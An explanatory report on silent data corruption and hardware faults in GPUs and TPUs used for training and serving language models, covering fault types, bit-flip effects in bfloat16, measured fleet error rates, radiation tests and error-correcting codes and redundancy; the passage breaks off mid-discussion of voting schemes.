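# Hardware faults and silent data corruption as threats to AI safety guarantees

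## What hardware faults are, and what counts as a safety guarantee

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without any error signal. It occurs in accelerators such as GPUs, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a test at the Chinese company ByteDance in which a faulty GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication about 920,000 times. Where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

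People who argue that an AI system is safe mostly reason about its software: what it learned in training, what has been proved about its code, and what operators can do if it misbehaves. They assume that the hardware does the arithmetic as written. When tens of thousands of accelerators work on one job, some of them will compute incorrect results.

### From a fault to wrong behaviour

A fault is a physical defect or disturbance in hardware, such as a worn circuit or a particle strike. It affects a program's output only if the program uses the affected circuit with data that expose the fault, the circuit produces a wrong value, and that value survives later computations. Many wrong values don't survive, because a later step overwrites them, multiplies them by zero or rounds the difference away. A language model's final step picks the next word from a list of scores, so a small error in the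 scores often doesn't change the word.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of hardware faults using definitions from the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A benign fault does not affect the program's output. A corrected fault produces a wrong value that the hardware repairs, typically with an error-correcting code (extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair a limited number of flipped bits). In a detected unrecoverable error, hardware or software detects the error but cannot repair it, so the program stops. In silent data corruption, the output is wrong and nothing reports the error. A program can also hang, or crash because a wrong value makes it try to access memory it isn't allowed to use.

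Tung and colleagues studied permanent defects by simulating a data-centre GPU gate by gate, holding one signal at a time at 0 or 1, and comparing the resulting memory with that of a healthy run. They counted about 25,000 cases of SDC, nearly as many as the roughly 28,000 detected errors or hangs. The ratio may differ in a working fleet, because the programs were small test routines and they had filtered out defects that those routines could not reach.

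One class of fault can also lead to another. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance training job in which a GPU silently corrupted a count of how many pieces of text each part of the model would receive. The error had no immediate effect, but a later operation received incompatible inputs, and the program crashed at a line of code that contained no bug. Engineers usually suspect the software first in such cases and can spend weeks searching for the cause.

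### Why chips go wrong

Transient faults occur once, and their textbook cause is a particle strike. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere. When a neutron hits an atomic nucleus inside a chip, the charged fragments can release enough charge to cause a bit flip, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the packaging can also flip bits. Engineers call the wrong bit a soft error because the circuit is unharmed and works properly once new data overwrite the bit.

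Permanent faults persist once they appear. Some date from manufacture. Others develop with use, for example through electromigration, in which the current in a wire gradually carries away its metal atoms (Deutsch, Ulitzsch et al., *ML Accelerator Reliability*, 2025).

Intermittent faults recur, but only under certain conditions. A circuit's signals need time to settle, and that time depends on voltage, temperature and the resistance of the wires. Designers therefore leave a safety margin, called a guardband, in the voltage and clock speed. A weak or ageing wire reduces this margin, and the circuit then fails when the chip runs hot, when the voltage dips, or when particular numbers use its slowest path. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes both intermittent and permanent faults to latent defects in the silicon, ageing, and aggressive scaling of voltage and frequency. *On the Vulnerability of FHE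 Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) adds design bugs that escaped testing to these causes.

Ageing seems to matter a good deal for GPUs. Stress tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the silent corruption cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, and 40 per cent appeared around a year after deployment. The chip vendor's analysis suggested that the cause was resistance drift, in which sustained heavy computation slowly changes the resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors.

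Studies use different terms for these faults. Lei and colleagues call all the faults they detected permanent because each recurred on the same GPU. But one faulty GPU ran an identical small training program 50 times and went wrong only once, which is an intermittent fault in the stricter sense. Another passed every diagnostic test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Meta (2025) uses "transient" even more loosely, for load-dependent faults and random crashes. Failure rates also vary widely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in a hundred million replays.

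### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

Much of the arithmetic in large models uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and seven hold a fraction *f*. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.f

with 1.f read in binary. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110, and its fraction is zero. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

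| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| second exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| last exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| first fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| last fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.50390625 |

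The last flip changes the value by less than 1 per cent, about as much as ordinary rounding. Flipping the top exponent bit turns one half into a number with 39 digits. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping the exponent bit with place value 2^p multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), which is a factor of 2 for the lowest bit and 2¹²⁸ for the highest. A flip in the fraction never changes a number by more than half its size. An exponent bit that flips from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, which a network often tolerates, while a flip from 0 to 1 makes the number larger. Nearly all the weights of a trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and every number that small has a 0 in the top exponent position.

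Experiments with whole models confirm that the damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), flipping the top exponent bit during a computation cut a Phi language model's score on a set of yes-or-no questions to 62.79, while flips in other positions gave scores between 80.46 and 92.89. That test used float16, which has five exponent bits. Recovery from flips was worse in bfloat16, which has more exponent bits.

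A single flipped exponent bit is not typical of the errors that defective logic produces. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of all corrupted values were zero. Among the corruptions that flipped bits, fewer than 40 per cent involved only one bit, and exponent bits flipped least often because exponent circuits are simpler than those for the fraction. Infinities and invalid numbers, which software can detect with little computation, made up about 1 per cent. Defective logic will therefore produce plausible wrong numbers more often than absurd ones, and the plausible ones are harder to catch.

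### Counting failures

Reliability engineers express failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time: the number of failures per billion device-hours. If the rate stays constant,

expected failures = (FIT ÷ 10⁹) × devices × hours.

Memory errors that are rare on one GPU become frequent across a large cluster. Ko and colleagues report that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 405B 72 times over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The GPUs ran for a total of about 21.2 million hours, so the rate was roughly 3,400 FIT per GPU. At that rate, a single GPU would have one such error about every 34 years on average, while the cluster had one every 18 hours.

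Operators can count those errors because they were detected. The rate of silent errors is much harder to determine. The blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring it "a contradiction in terms" and notes that silent errors have several causes, whose shares vary over time and space. The formula also has to be used carefully when a few bad chips cause most of the errors, as at ByteDance. An average rate may then predict a fleet's total quite well but describe hardly any individual chip, and even a bad chip's rate changes as the chip ages.

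### How models run across many chips

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a large language model. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual next words, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (the gradient), and adjust the weights. Engineers spread this work over thousands of chips for weeks or months. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different text; in pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers and pass their results along. The copies pool their gradients at each step so that they all make the same update. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes, one defective chip can therefore corrupt every copy. The corruption also goes into the next saved version of the model. Meta warns that a wrong gradient within the normal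 range looks correct, so training appears to progress without real improvement. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists high temperatures, the stress of the workload, and the large number of devices as conditions that make faults more likely during training.

To serve the finished model, a company loads copies of the weights onto many groups of chips, each of which answers requests independently. A passing error in a calculation may spoil only one answer. Because the weights no longer change, a flipped bit in a stored weight stays in use until somebody reloads them, and a defective circuit can keep causing errors until somebody removes the chip. One error can also affect several requests that begin with the same text, because serving software can keep a single copy of the intermediate values for that text and use it for all of them. *Bit-Flip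 Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested this by flipping single bits in such shared values while Qwen3-8B handled 2 to 32 requests at once. Except when the flip hit the top exponent bit, the altered answers stayed close to the correct ones in wording and meaning, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect them.

The groups of chips can also be of different types. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and other hardware, and in August and September 2025 a configuration error on its TPU servers corrupted some models' output for several days. The problem was in software rather than the chips, but users still got corrupted answers from a model whose weights were sound.

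### The safety assurances at stake

Developers have quite different grounds for believing an AI system safe, and only proof amounts to a guarantee in the strict sense.

A verified safety property is a statement about a system's behaviour that has been proved from stated assumptions. For example, one might prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture within a certain distance of a reference picture, or that a control program never sends a motor a command above some limit. The proof covers every case within its scope, including cases nobody would think to test. But it is about a mathematical description of the program, and it assumes, often tacitly, that the processor executes each instruction according to its specification. Silent data corruption (SDC) violates that assumption, so the theorem remains true of the mathematical description but no longer guarantees how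 the program behaves on the physical machine.

Most of what people call the safety of a language model is a weaker kind of guarantee. A trained safety property is a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, that is stored in the model's weights and checked by tests. Evaluators give the model a sample of requests and infer from its answers how it will behave in use. They assume that the deployed weights match the tested weights bit for bit, or nearly so, and that the serving chips compute the same function from them as the test chips did. A test of ten thousand requests would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred million runs, and it provides no information about chips that weren't used in the test.

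The hardware used for testing may itself be faulty. Deutsch and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, while simulating an accelerator with one bit stuck at 0. Accuracy on the training data, computed with the fault present, looked normal, but accuracy on separate validation images, computed without the fault, fell steadily as training went on. The researchers suspect that the network had adapted to the fault and performed poorly without it. A developer who tested only on the chip used for training could therefore have approved a nearly useless model. However, the study covers a single fault in a small network, and the researchers had yet to establish when the effect occurs.

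Operational safeguards are meant to work even if the model behaves unsafely. One such safeguard is a shutdown mechanism, which lets people or an automatic controller stop the system. It needs a working path from the command to whatever cuts the power or ends the program, and an accurate report that the system has stopped. That report can be out of date because, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* explains, data centres generally detect failures by inferring a component's state from silence, elapsed time or occasional probes.

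Monitoring means that people or programs watch the system's outputs, or its internal values, for problems. An automated monitor is also a computation, often another neural network, so it depends on its own hardware doing arithmetic correctly. Meta notes that corruption in a serving system can bypass privacy or integrity policies. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the error registers, performance counters, clock frequencies and temperatures all looked the same as on healthy ones, so watching these indicators is not enough to catch such faults. Developers who combine several safeguards also rely on them to fail independently. If a model and its monitor share a chip, one fault may corrupt both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

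## How often accelerators compute wrong answers without warning

Data-centre operators first found silent corruption in ordinary processors (CPUs). *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) reports that Google's engineers noticed it in 2016 and 2017. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021), a paper from Google, described processor cores that sometimes miscalculate. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) reported that Facebook, now Meta, ran a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of CPUs that returned wrong results without reporting an error. Alibaba published a study of its own CPUs in 2023. These reports showed that many broken chips keep running, although designers of large computer systems had often assumed that they would crash or hang.

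### One chip in a thousand

Meta estimates that silent data corruption occurs in accelerators at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft errors. Meta does not give a time period or say how many devices the estimate is based on, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude.

Mitra and colleagues estimate that Google has to replace about 5,000 chips per million over their lifetime because of "test escapes", manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500. Google ran long tests on some of the replaced chips and estimates that about 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms from four hardware generations, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. The newest platform had a rate of 625, but its defects had had the least time to appear. Mitra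 and colleagues treat all these numbers as lower bounds because they repeatedly thought their tests were thorough, then found more bad chips with new tests.

Google measured how often defective chips compute wrong answers by inserting checks into thousands of training workloads, covering 1 per cent of the running time. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days). The median for defective CPUs was similar, at 820,000. Such a chip can easily pass a day-long test and still spoil a training run that lasts months.

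### Rates in large training runs

Zheng and colleagues relate that Google reported one silent corruption event every week or two during the training of its first Gemini models, but calculating a rate per chip would also require the number of chips. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) instead gives a share of training steps. The system repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps because some measurement looked suspicious, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. Corruption was therefore confirmed in 0.015 per cent of all steps, or roughly one in 6,700.

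Meta's figures for Llama 3 do make it possible to calculate a rate per chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54-day period described earlier, and attributes six of them (1.4 per cent) to silent data corruption. The period covered about 21.2 million GPU-hours, so there was about one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

The best count so far comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues checked calculations during training itself. They found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours:

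35,000,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs accumulates that many hours in about eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 19 hours.

Meta has since published data from a larger job, on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, attribute 37 interruptions, 5.5 per cent of the total, to silent corruption or numerical errors such as invalid numbers. They report 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as Meta's Llama 3 servers did, corruption or numerical errors interrupted the job once per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

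| Data | Events | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | 3.5 million | 15 days | 35 hours |
| Lei and colleagues, whole period | 18 incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Lei and colleagues, first half | 13 incidents | 1.3 million | 6 days | 13 hours |
| Lei and colleagues, second half | 5 incidents | 3.5 million | 15 days | 35 hours |
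| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 interruptions | 1.5 million | 6 days | 15 hours |

The rates differ by less than a factor of three, which is close agreement for such small counts. Even if incidents were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for six events would run from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million GPU-hours, and for 18 events from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million.

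Some reported numbers are much larger. Zheng and colleagues cite 6,096 "implicit errors" in ByteDance's clusters over three months, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives 5,948 implicit failures for the same monitoring system. The system flags these failures based on symptoms such as a fivefold jump in the training loss (the measure of the model's prediction error). Software bugs or unstable training can also cause such symptoms, so neither figure is a count of silent corruption.

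### Why the counts are too low

ByteDance's 18 incidents are a minimum. The company stress-tests every GPU before training, so engineers had already removed the plainly defective chips when the study began. During training, the checks on large matrix multiplications covered only a sample of the calculations, to save time, and some simpler operations weren't checked. One more faulty GPU was found by other means, because it had corrupted a calculation outside the checked part of the model. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but engineers could never reproduce a fault on it, so Lei and colleagues don't count it among the 13 faulty GPUs.

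The Llama 3 figure leaves out more, since it includes only corruption that interrupted the job. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Counting just those three would give one per 12 million GPU-hours, so visible corruption was about three times as frequent at Meta, although Meta's total looks lower. Chance could explain the difference, since there were only three such events at ByteDance and six at Meta. The comparison still shows how much a published rate depends on what the operator could detect.

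### Repeat offenders

Lei and colleagues traced their 18 incidents to 13 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 interruptions to only seven servers. A defective chip will keep causing incidents while it stays in service, so the count depends partly on how quickly the operator finds and removes it.

This probably explains much of the decline at ByteDance from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. A company checking a fleet for the first time should therefore expect more incidents at first than the average suggests, and fewer after some months, unless chips go bad as fast as engineers remove them.

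Counting defective chips avoids some of this difficulty. ByteDance's jobs used around 10,000 GPUs. If the same 10,000 supplied all 35 million GPU-hours, the deployment lasted about five months and 1.3 GPUs per thousand proved faulty, a rate close to Meta's and Google's estimates.

Google's numbers also give a rough check on the incident rate. At one defective chip per thousand, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators has ten defective chips. If each produces a wrong output every 1,100 hours, the cluster produces one about every four and a half days, compared with one every eight days at ByteDance. The true average error rate could be much higher, because the calculation uses the rate for the median defective chip, and a few very bad chips could produce most of the errors.

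### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues studied how 23 GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters failed, all of them with confirmed silent corruption. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 had disrupted training, either by crashing it or by producing results so odd that engineers stopped the job. The study doesn't give the size of the fleet, so it can't show how common defective GPUs are. Its sample also leans towards GPUs whose errors somebody noticed.

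Stress tests caught a quarter of the cases before deployment. Another 25 per cent appeared within the first two months of use, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent around a year after deployment. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them more often over time.

In Google's data, too, most defects emerged in service. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12 per cent of the machines with defective chips. The two companies disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues regard the late cases as early-life failures, manufacturing defects that worsen in use, and they discount ordinary ageing because the chips fail long before the end of their expected lives. Zheng and colleagues blame accumulated wear from heavy computation, citing the vendor's finding of resistance drift. Both could be right if heavy use wears out spots that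 were weak from the start. The timing of the failures can't settle the question, and physical analysis hasn't either. Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips back to vendors, and the vendors could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of those.

The 23 GPUs also failed in different operations. Four first failed in matrix multiplication, four in a step that routes text between specialised parts of a model, and three in attention, which a language model uses to relate words to one another. The other 12 first failed in six other kinds of operation, including simple averaging.

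Zheng and colleagues then tested the four GPUs with matrix multiplication errors in several number formats. A GPU has general-purpose arithmetic circuits and separate matrix units, and each handles certain formats:

| GPU | General circuits, 32-bit | General circuits, 64-bit | Matrix units, bfloat16 and float16 | Matrix units, TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | Matrix units, 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
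| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |

All four GPUs were correct in the two 16-bit formats. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for higher precision fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. AI training relies heavily on 16-bit arithmetic, so it would benefit if 16-bit circuits do fail less often, but four GPUs are too few to establish this. One of the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues examined made its errors in bfloat16 multiplication on a matrix unit, the same kind of operation that these four got right.

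The errors also depended on the numbers being multiplied. In 32-bit tests on three defective GPUs, two gave wrong results over the whole range of inputs, while the third failed only when the inputs lay within certain bands. The third GPU's errors were smaller than a thousandth, so they could easily disappear in later steps. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, so an operator might notice the fault from the delay alone.

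The GPUs differed most in how often they failed, with replay error rates that ranged, as noted earlier, from 100 per cent down to one in a hundred million (10⁻⁶ per cent). If a GPU fails with probability *p* on each replay, and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* replays is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A million replays would give about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the rarest fault, and a 95 per cent chance would take roughly 300 million. Closer monitoring can also make faults harder to detect. When the researchers added heavy monitoring code to two of the GPUs, the error rates fell, presumably because the extra code changed the timing of the operations. An operator who observes an error can therefore confirm that a GPU is defective, but can hardly prove that one is sound.

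### What the wrong values look like

Fleet studies show when a chip fails but rarely which circuit is responsible. Tung and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, started from the circuits in their gate-by-gate simulation, which took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 600 million corrupted values.

The mix of zeros and plausible wrong numbers depended on where the defect was. Defects in control circuits, which schedule the GPU's work, often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processing block's output, mostly by leaving zeros where results should have been. Defects in arithmetic circuits each corrupted fewer values, but the wrong values were more often plausible numbers. Arithmetic circuits take up most of the chip, so more defects will occur there.

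In the simulation, the errors were also often regularly spaced, recurring at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth memory address. A GPU commonly runs its calculations in groups of 32 that share circuits, so one defect can affect the same positions in every group.

Real GPUs have shown similar regularity. Lei and colleagues mapped one faulty GPU's errors in a 768-by-2,048 result matrix. The wrong numbers mostly came in runs of four neighbours, repeated at fixed intervals in both directions, and the researchers traced them all to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit. In a case Salpekar and colleagues investigated, 32 consecutive weights in a model with two trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The match with the group size may be a coincidence, but a shared defective circuit could produce it.

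CPUs seem to fail differently from GPUs. Tung and colleagues cite Alibaba's study, in which 72 to 98 per cent of corruptions involved a single flipped bit, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip corruptions in their own GPU simulation. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Alibaba observed real processors, while Tung and colleagues simulated signals stuck at 0 or 1. Real defects also include weak wires that only slow a signal down. Tung and colleagues argue that the effects of such defects would spread through the same circuits and leave similar errors. This is reasonable, but they did not test it.

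Memory can still produce the textbook error, a single flipped bit. Lei and colleagues found a GPU at ByteDance that stored a number during the forward pass of training and later read it back with one bit changed, while the memory's error-correcting code reported nothing. Zheng and colleagues, at the same company, rule out memory as a source of silent corruption because error-correcting codes protect it. The faulty GPU suggests that they are usually right, but not always.

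### Accelerators in a particle beam

Engineers measure soft errors directly by putting a chip in a particle beam, which delivers years' worth of radiation in minutes or hours. Google did this with its Trillium TPU because it is considering data centres in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the TPUs ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete language-model workload while exposed to 67 MeV protons.

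Silent corruption occurred once per 14 to 20 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), depending on the workload. This was more than twice as often as memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, which occurred once per 44 rad. The silent errors came mainly from the arithmetic and control circuits and the small on-chip memories. Lasting damage was less of a concern. The main memory began to malfunction after 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad that Google expects over five years in orbit, and one chip computed correctly up to 15,000 rad.

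In the planned orbit, a shielded TPU would receive about 150 rad a year. At one silent error per 17 rad, it would make about nine errors a year, or one every 41 days. Google puts this at roughly one error per three million answers, assuming one answer a second, and considers that rate probably acceptable for serving a model. It leaves the effect on training open, with good reason, because in a job on 10,000 such chips, one of them would make an error about every six minutes. A healthy TPU in orbit would make errors about as often as Google's median defective accelerator does on the ground.

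The same experiment allows a rough estimate for healthy chips on the ground. From the beam data, Google calculated a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip, which is the number of silent errors divided by the number of protons that passed through each square centimetre. At sea level in New York, the usual reference point, about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. If neutrons upset the chip about as readily as protons do, the error rate is

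13 × (6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The silent error rate is about 100 FIT, or one error per 8 to 13 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 TPUs would have one every five to eight weeks. The rate would be higher at altitude, where the atmosphere stops fewer neutrons, and a different chip might be more or less sensitive.

### One-off flips and recurring defects

Research on soft errors assumes random, one-off bit flips that can strike any chip, and many fault injection tools simulate these. Fleet reports instead describe particular chips that repeatedly produce errors, as in all 18 incidents at ByteDance.

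Some of this contrast comes from how operators count. Google calls a chip corrupting only if engineers can find a program that produces wrong results on it, and Zheng and colleagues confirmed their faulty GPUs by replaying the workload. A chip hit once by a neutron would appear healthy in both tests, and operators would record the error as unexplained or as a software bug. Selection less easily explains the results of Lei and colleagues, because their system compared calculations during training and could also have caught a one-off error.

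Google's median defective accelerator makes about 916,000 errors per billion hours. Radiation would cause about 100 in a healthy chip at sea level, judging by the beam data, so the defective chip's error rate is about 9,000 times higher. But only one chip in a thousand is defective, so across a whole fleet, recurring errors from defects outnumber one-off errors from radiation by about nine to one.

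If ByteDance's GPUs were as sensitive to radiation as Google's TPUs, this estimate implies about three or four silent errors from radiation in 35 million GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues found none. Because the expected number was so small and the checking was only partial, this is not surprising and doesn't show that such errors are absent.

Intermittent defects can also look like random bit flips. If a GPU makes errors in one run out of 50, at a different step each time, the errors seem random until somebody notices that they all come from the same device. Detected memory errors also cluster. In *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that they came in bursts on three American supercomputers. Polaris, which has 2,240 GPUs, averaged 0.24 double-bit errors per GPU per day, or more than 500 a day across the machine, yet the average gap between errors was 47 hours. The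 bursts must therefore have averaged about a thousand errors each. The larger Perlmutter machine had nearly the same average gap, but its error rate per GPU was 270 times lower.

A single particle can cause a long series of wrong answers on a healthy chip. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small accelerator in a proton beam while it repeatedly classified the same ten pictures. In one event, it gave 39 wrong answers in a row, naming a category that none of the pictures belonged to. It kept running at its normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The radiation had probably corrupted a stored value that every later answer depended on.

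When testing an AI system by injecting faults, flipping one random bit per run imitates a particle strike on a healthy chip reasonably well. But to imitate a defective GPU, the test would have to corrupt groups of values in regular positions, often by setting them to zero, and repeat the corruption whenever the same circuit processes similar numbers.

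## Error-correcting codes, redundancy and checksums

A stored number alone doesn't show whether it is correct, so detecting an error requires something to compare it with, such as extra bits stored beside it, a second copy of the calculation, or a sum that the right answer must match. Some techniques only limit the damage a wrong number can do, without detecting the error.

### Codes for memory

The simplest code is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. If two bits flip, the total stays even and the error goes undetected.

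A Hamming code uses several parity bits, each covering a different selection of positions. Take the four data bits 1011 and number the positions of the stored word from 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits, and the data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Every position is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and each check covers the positions whose sum includes its own number:

| Check | Positions covered | Stored bits | After position 6 flips |
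|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 1 0 1 (even) | 0 1 0 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 1 1 1 (even) | 1 1 0 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 0 1 1 (even) | 0 0 0 1 (odd) |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 is the position of the wrong bit. The memory controller flips it back.

If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails. The controller would then flip position 1, which was correct, and leave three wrong bits. Designers therefore add one more parity bit over the whole word. A single flip makes this overall parity odd. Two flips leave it even but cause other checks to fail, so the controller reports an error that it cannot repair. Server memory commonly uses such a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting code, with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5 per cent more storage.

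Three flips make the overall parity odd again, so the controller may treat them as a single flip, change a fourth bit and report a successful correction. Designers can make this rarer by scattering the bits of each word across several memory chips, so that a particle strike or a dead chip affects only one bit per word.

Scrubbing keeps single flips from accumulating. A background process reads the whole memory at intervals, corrects any single flips and writes the words back. Suppose a word suffers independent flips at a rate of λ per hour and the process reaches it every T hours. The chance of two flips within one interval is about (λT)²/2, and *t* hours contain *t*/T intervals, so

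expected double errors ≈ λ²T*t*/2.

Scrubbing twice as often halves the number of double errors. It also adds memory traffic, so most systems do it when they are idle. Scrubbing doesn't help when one event flips several bits of a word at once. Zhu and colleagues found bursts of memory errors on supercomputers, which suggests that errors are often far from independent.

An error-correcting code in memory does not detect arithmetic errors, because its check bits are computed from whatever number arrives. If a defective circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 7, the memory stores 7 with valid check bits, and every later read passes the check. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of errors in language models, therefore leaves memory faults to error-correcting codes and examines errors in computation. It also excludes permanent faults as relatively easy to detect. That assumption looks optimistic for defects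 that cause errors as rarely as some of those at ByteDance.

Error-correcting codes can help detect arithmetic errors if the hardware also repeats the calculation. Ko and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, SwapCodes, that detects transient errors in a GPU by duplicating instructions and using the codes that already protect the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest memories.

### Lockstep pairs and voting

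In a lockstep pair, two identical processors execute the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that an error occurred but not which processor made it, according to lecture notes from Florida State University. The pair then has to stop or try again, so this design suits machines that are safe when they stop. Triple modular redundancy uses three processors, so the system can take a majority vote and keep running.

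The idea goes back to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He asked how to build a reliable machine when every part sometimes fails. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise his finding that enough redundancy can push the probability of error towards zero. This works only if the parts fail independently and rarely enough.

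Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two copies are wrong. Three different pairs could be wrong while the remaining copy is right, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three are wrong with probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.001, this gives 0.000003 − 0.000000002, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 300 times lower than for a single copy. The true risk of a silent error is often even lower, because two wrong copies outvote the third only if they return the same wrong answer. If all three differ, the voter can report an error.

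The formula assumes independent failures, as Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, states explicitly. It also assumes a voter that never fails. Small departures from either assumption use up much of the benefit. If a fraction *b* of each copy's failures hits all three copies at once, the vote fails with probability of about *bp* + 3(1 − *b*)²*p*². A voter that is itself wrong with probability *v* adds roughly *v*. With *p* = 0.001:

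| Arrangement | Probability of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| One copy | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Three independent copies, perfect voter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 per cent of failures shared, perfect voter | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 per cent of failures shared, perfect voter | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent copies, voter as unreliable as a copy | 1 × 10⁻³ |

Copies can share a failure because they draw on the same power supply or contain the same design bug. Running a calculation three times on one chip is the worst arrangement. It exposes a particle strike, which won't recur, but a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer each time, and a majority vote would then accept it. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) mentions a partial remedy called recomputing with shifted operands. The second run shifts the numbers by one or more bit positions, so a defective circuit affects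 a different digit and the answers disagree. This method doubles the computing time.

Where to vote matters as well. Suppose designers divide a machine into *m* equal modules, each failing with probability *p*/*m*, and vote after every module. The probability of failure becomes about

*m* × 3(*p*/*m*)² = 3*p*²/*m*,

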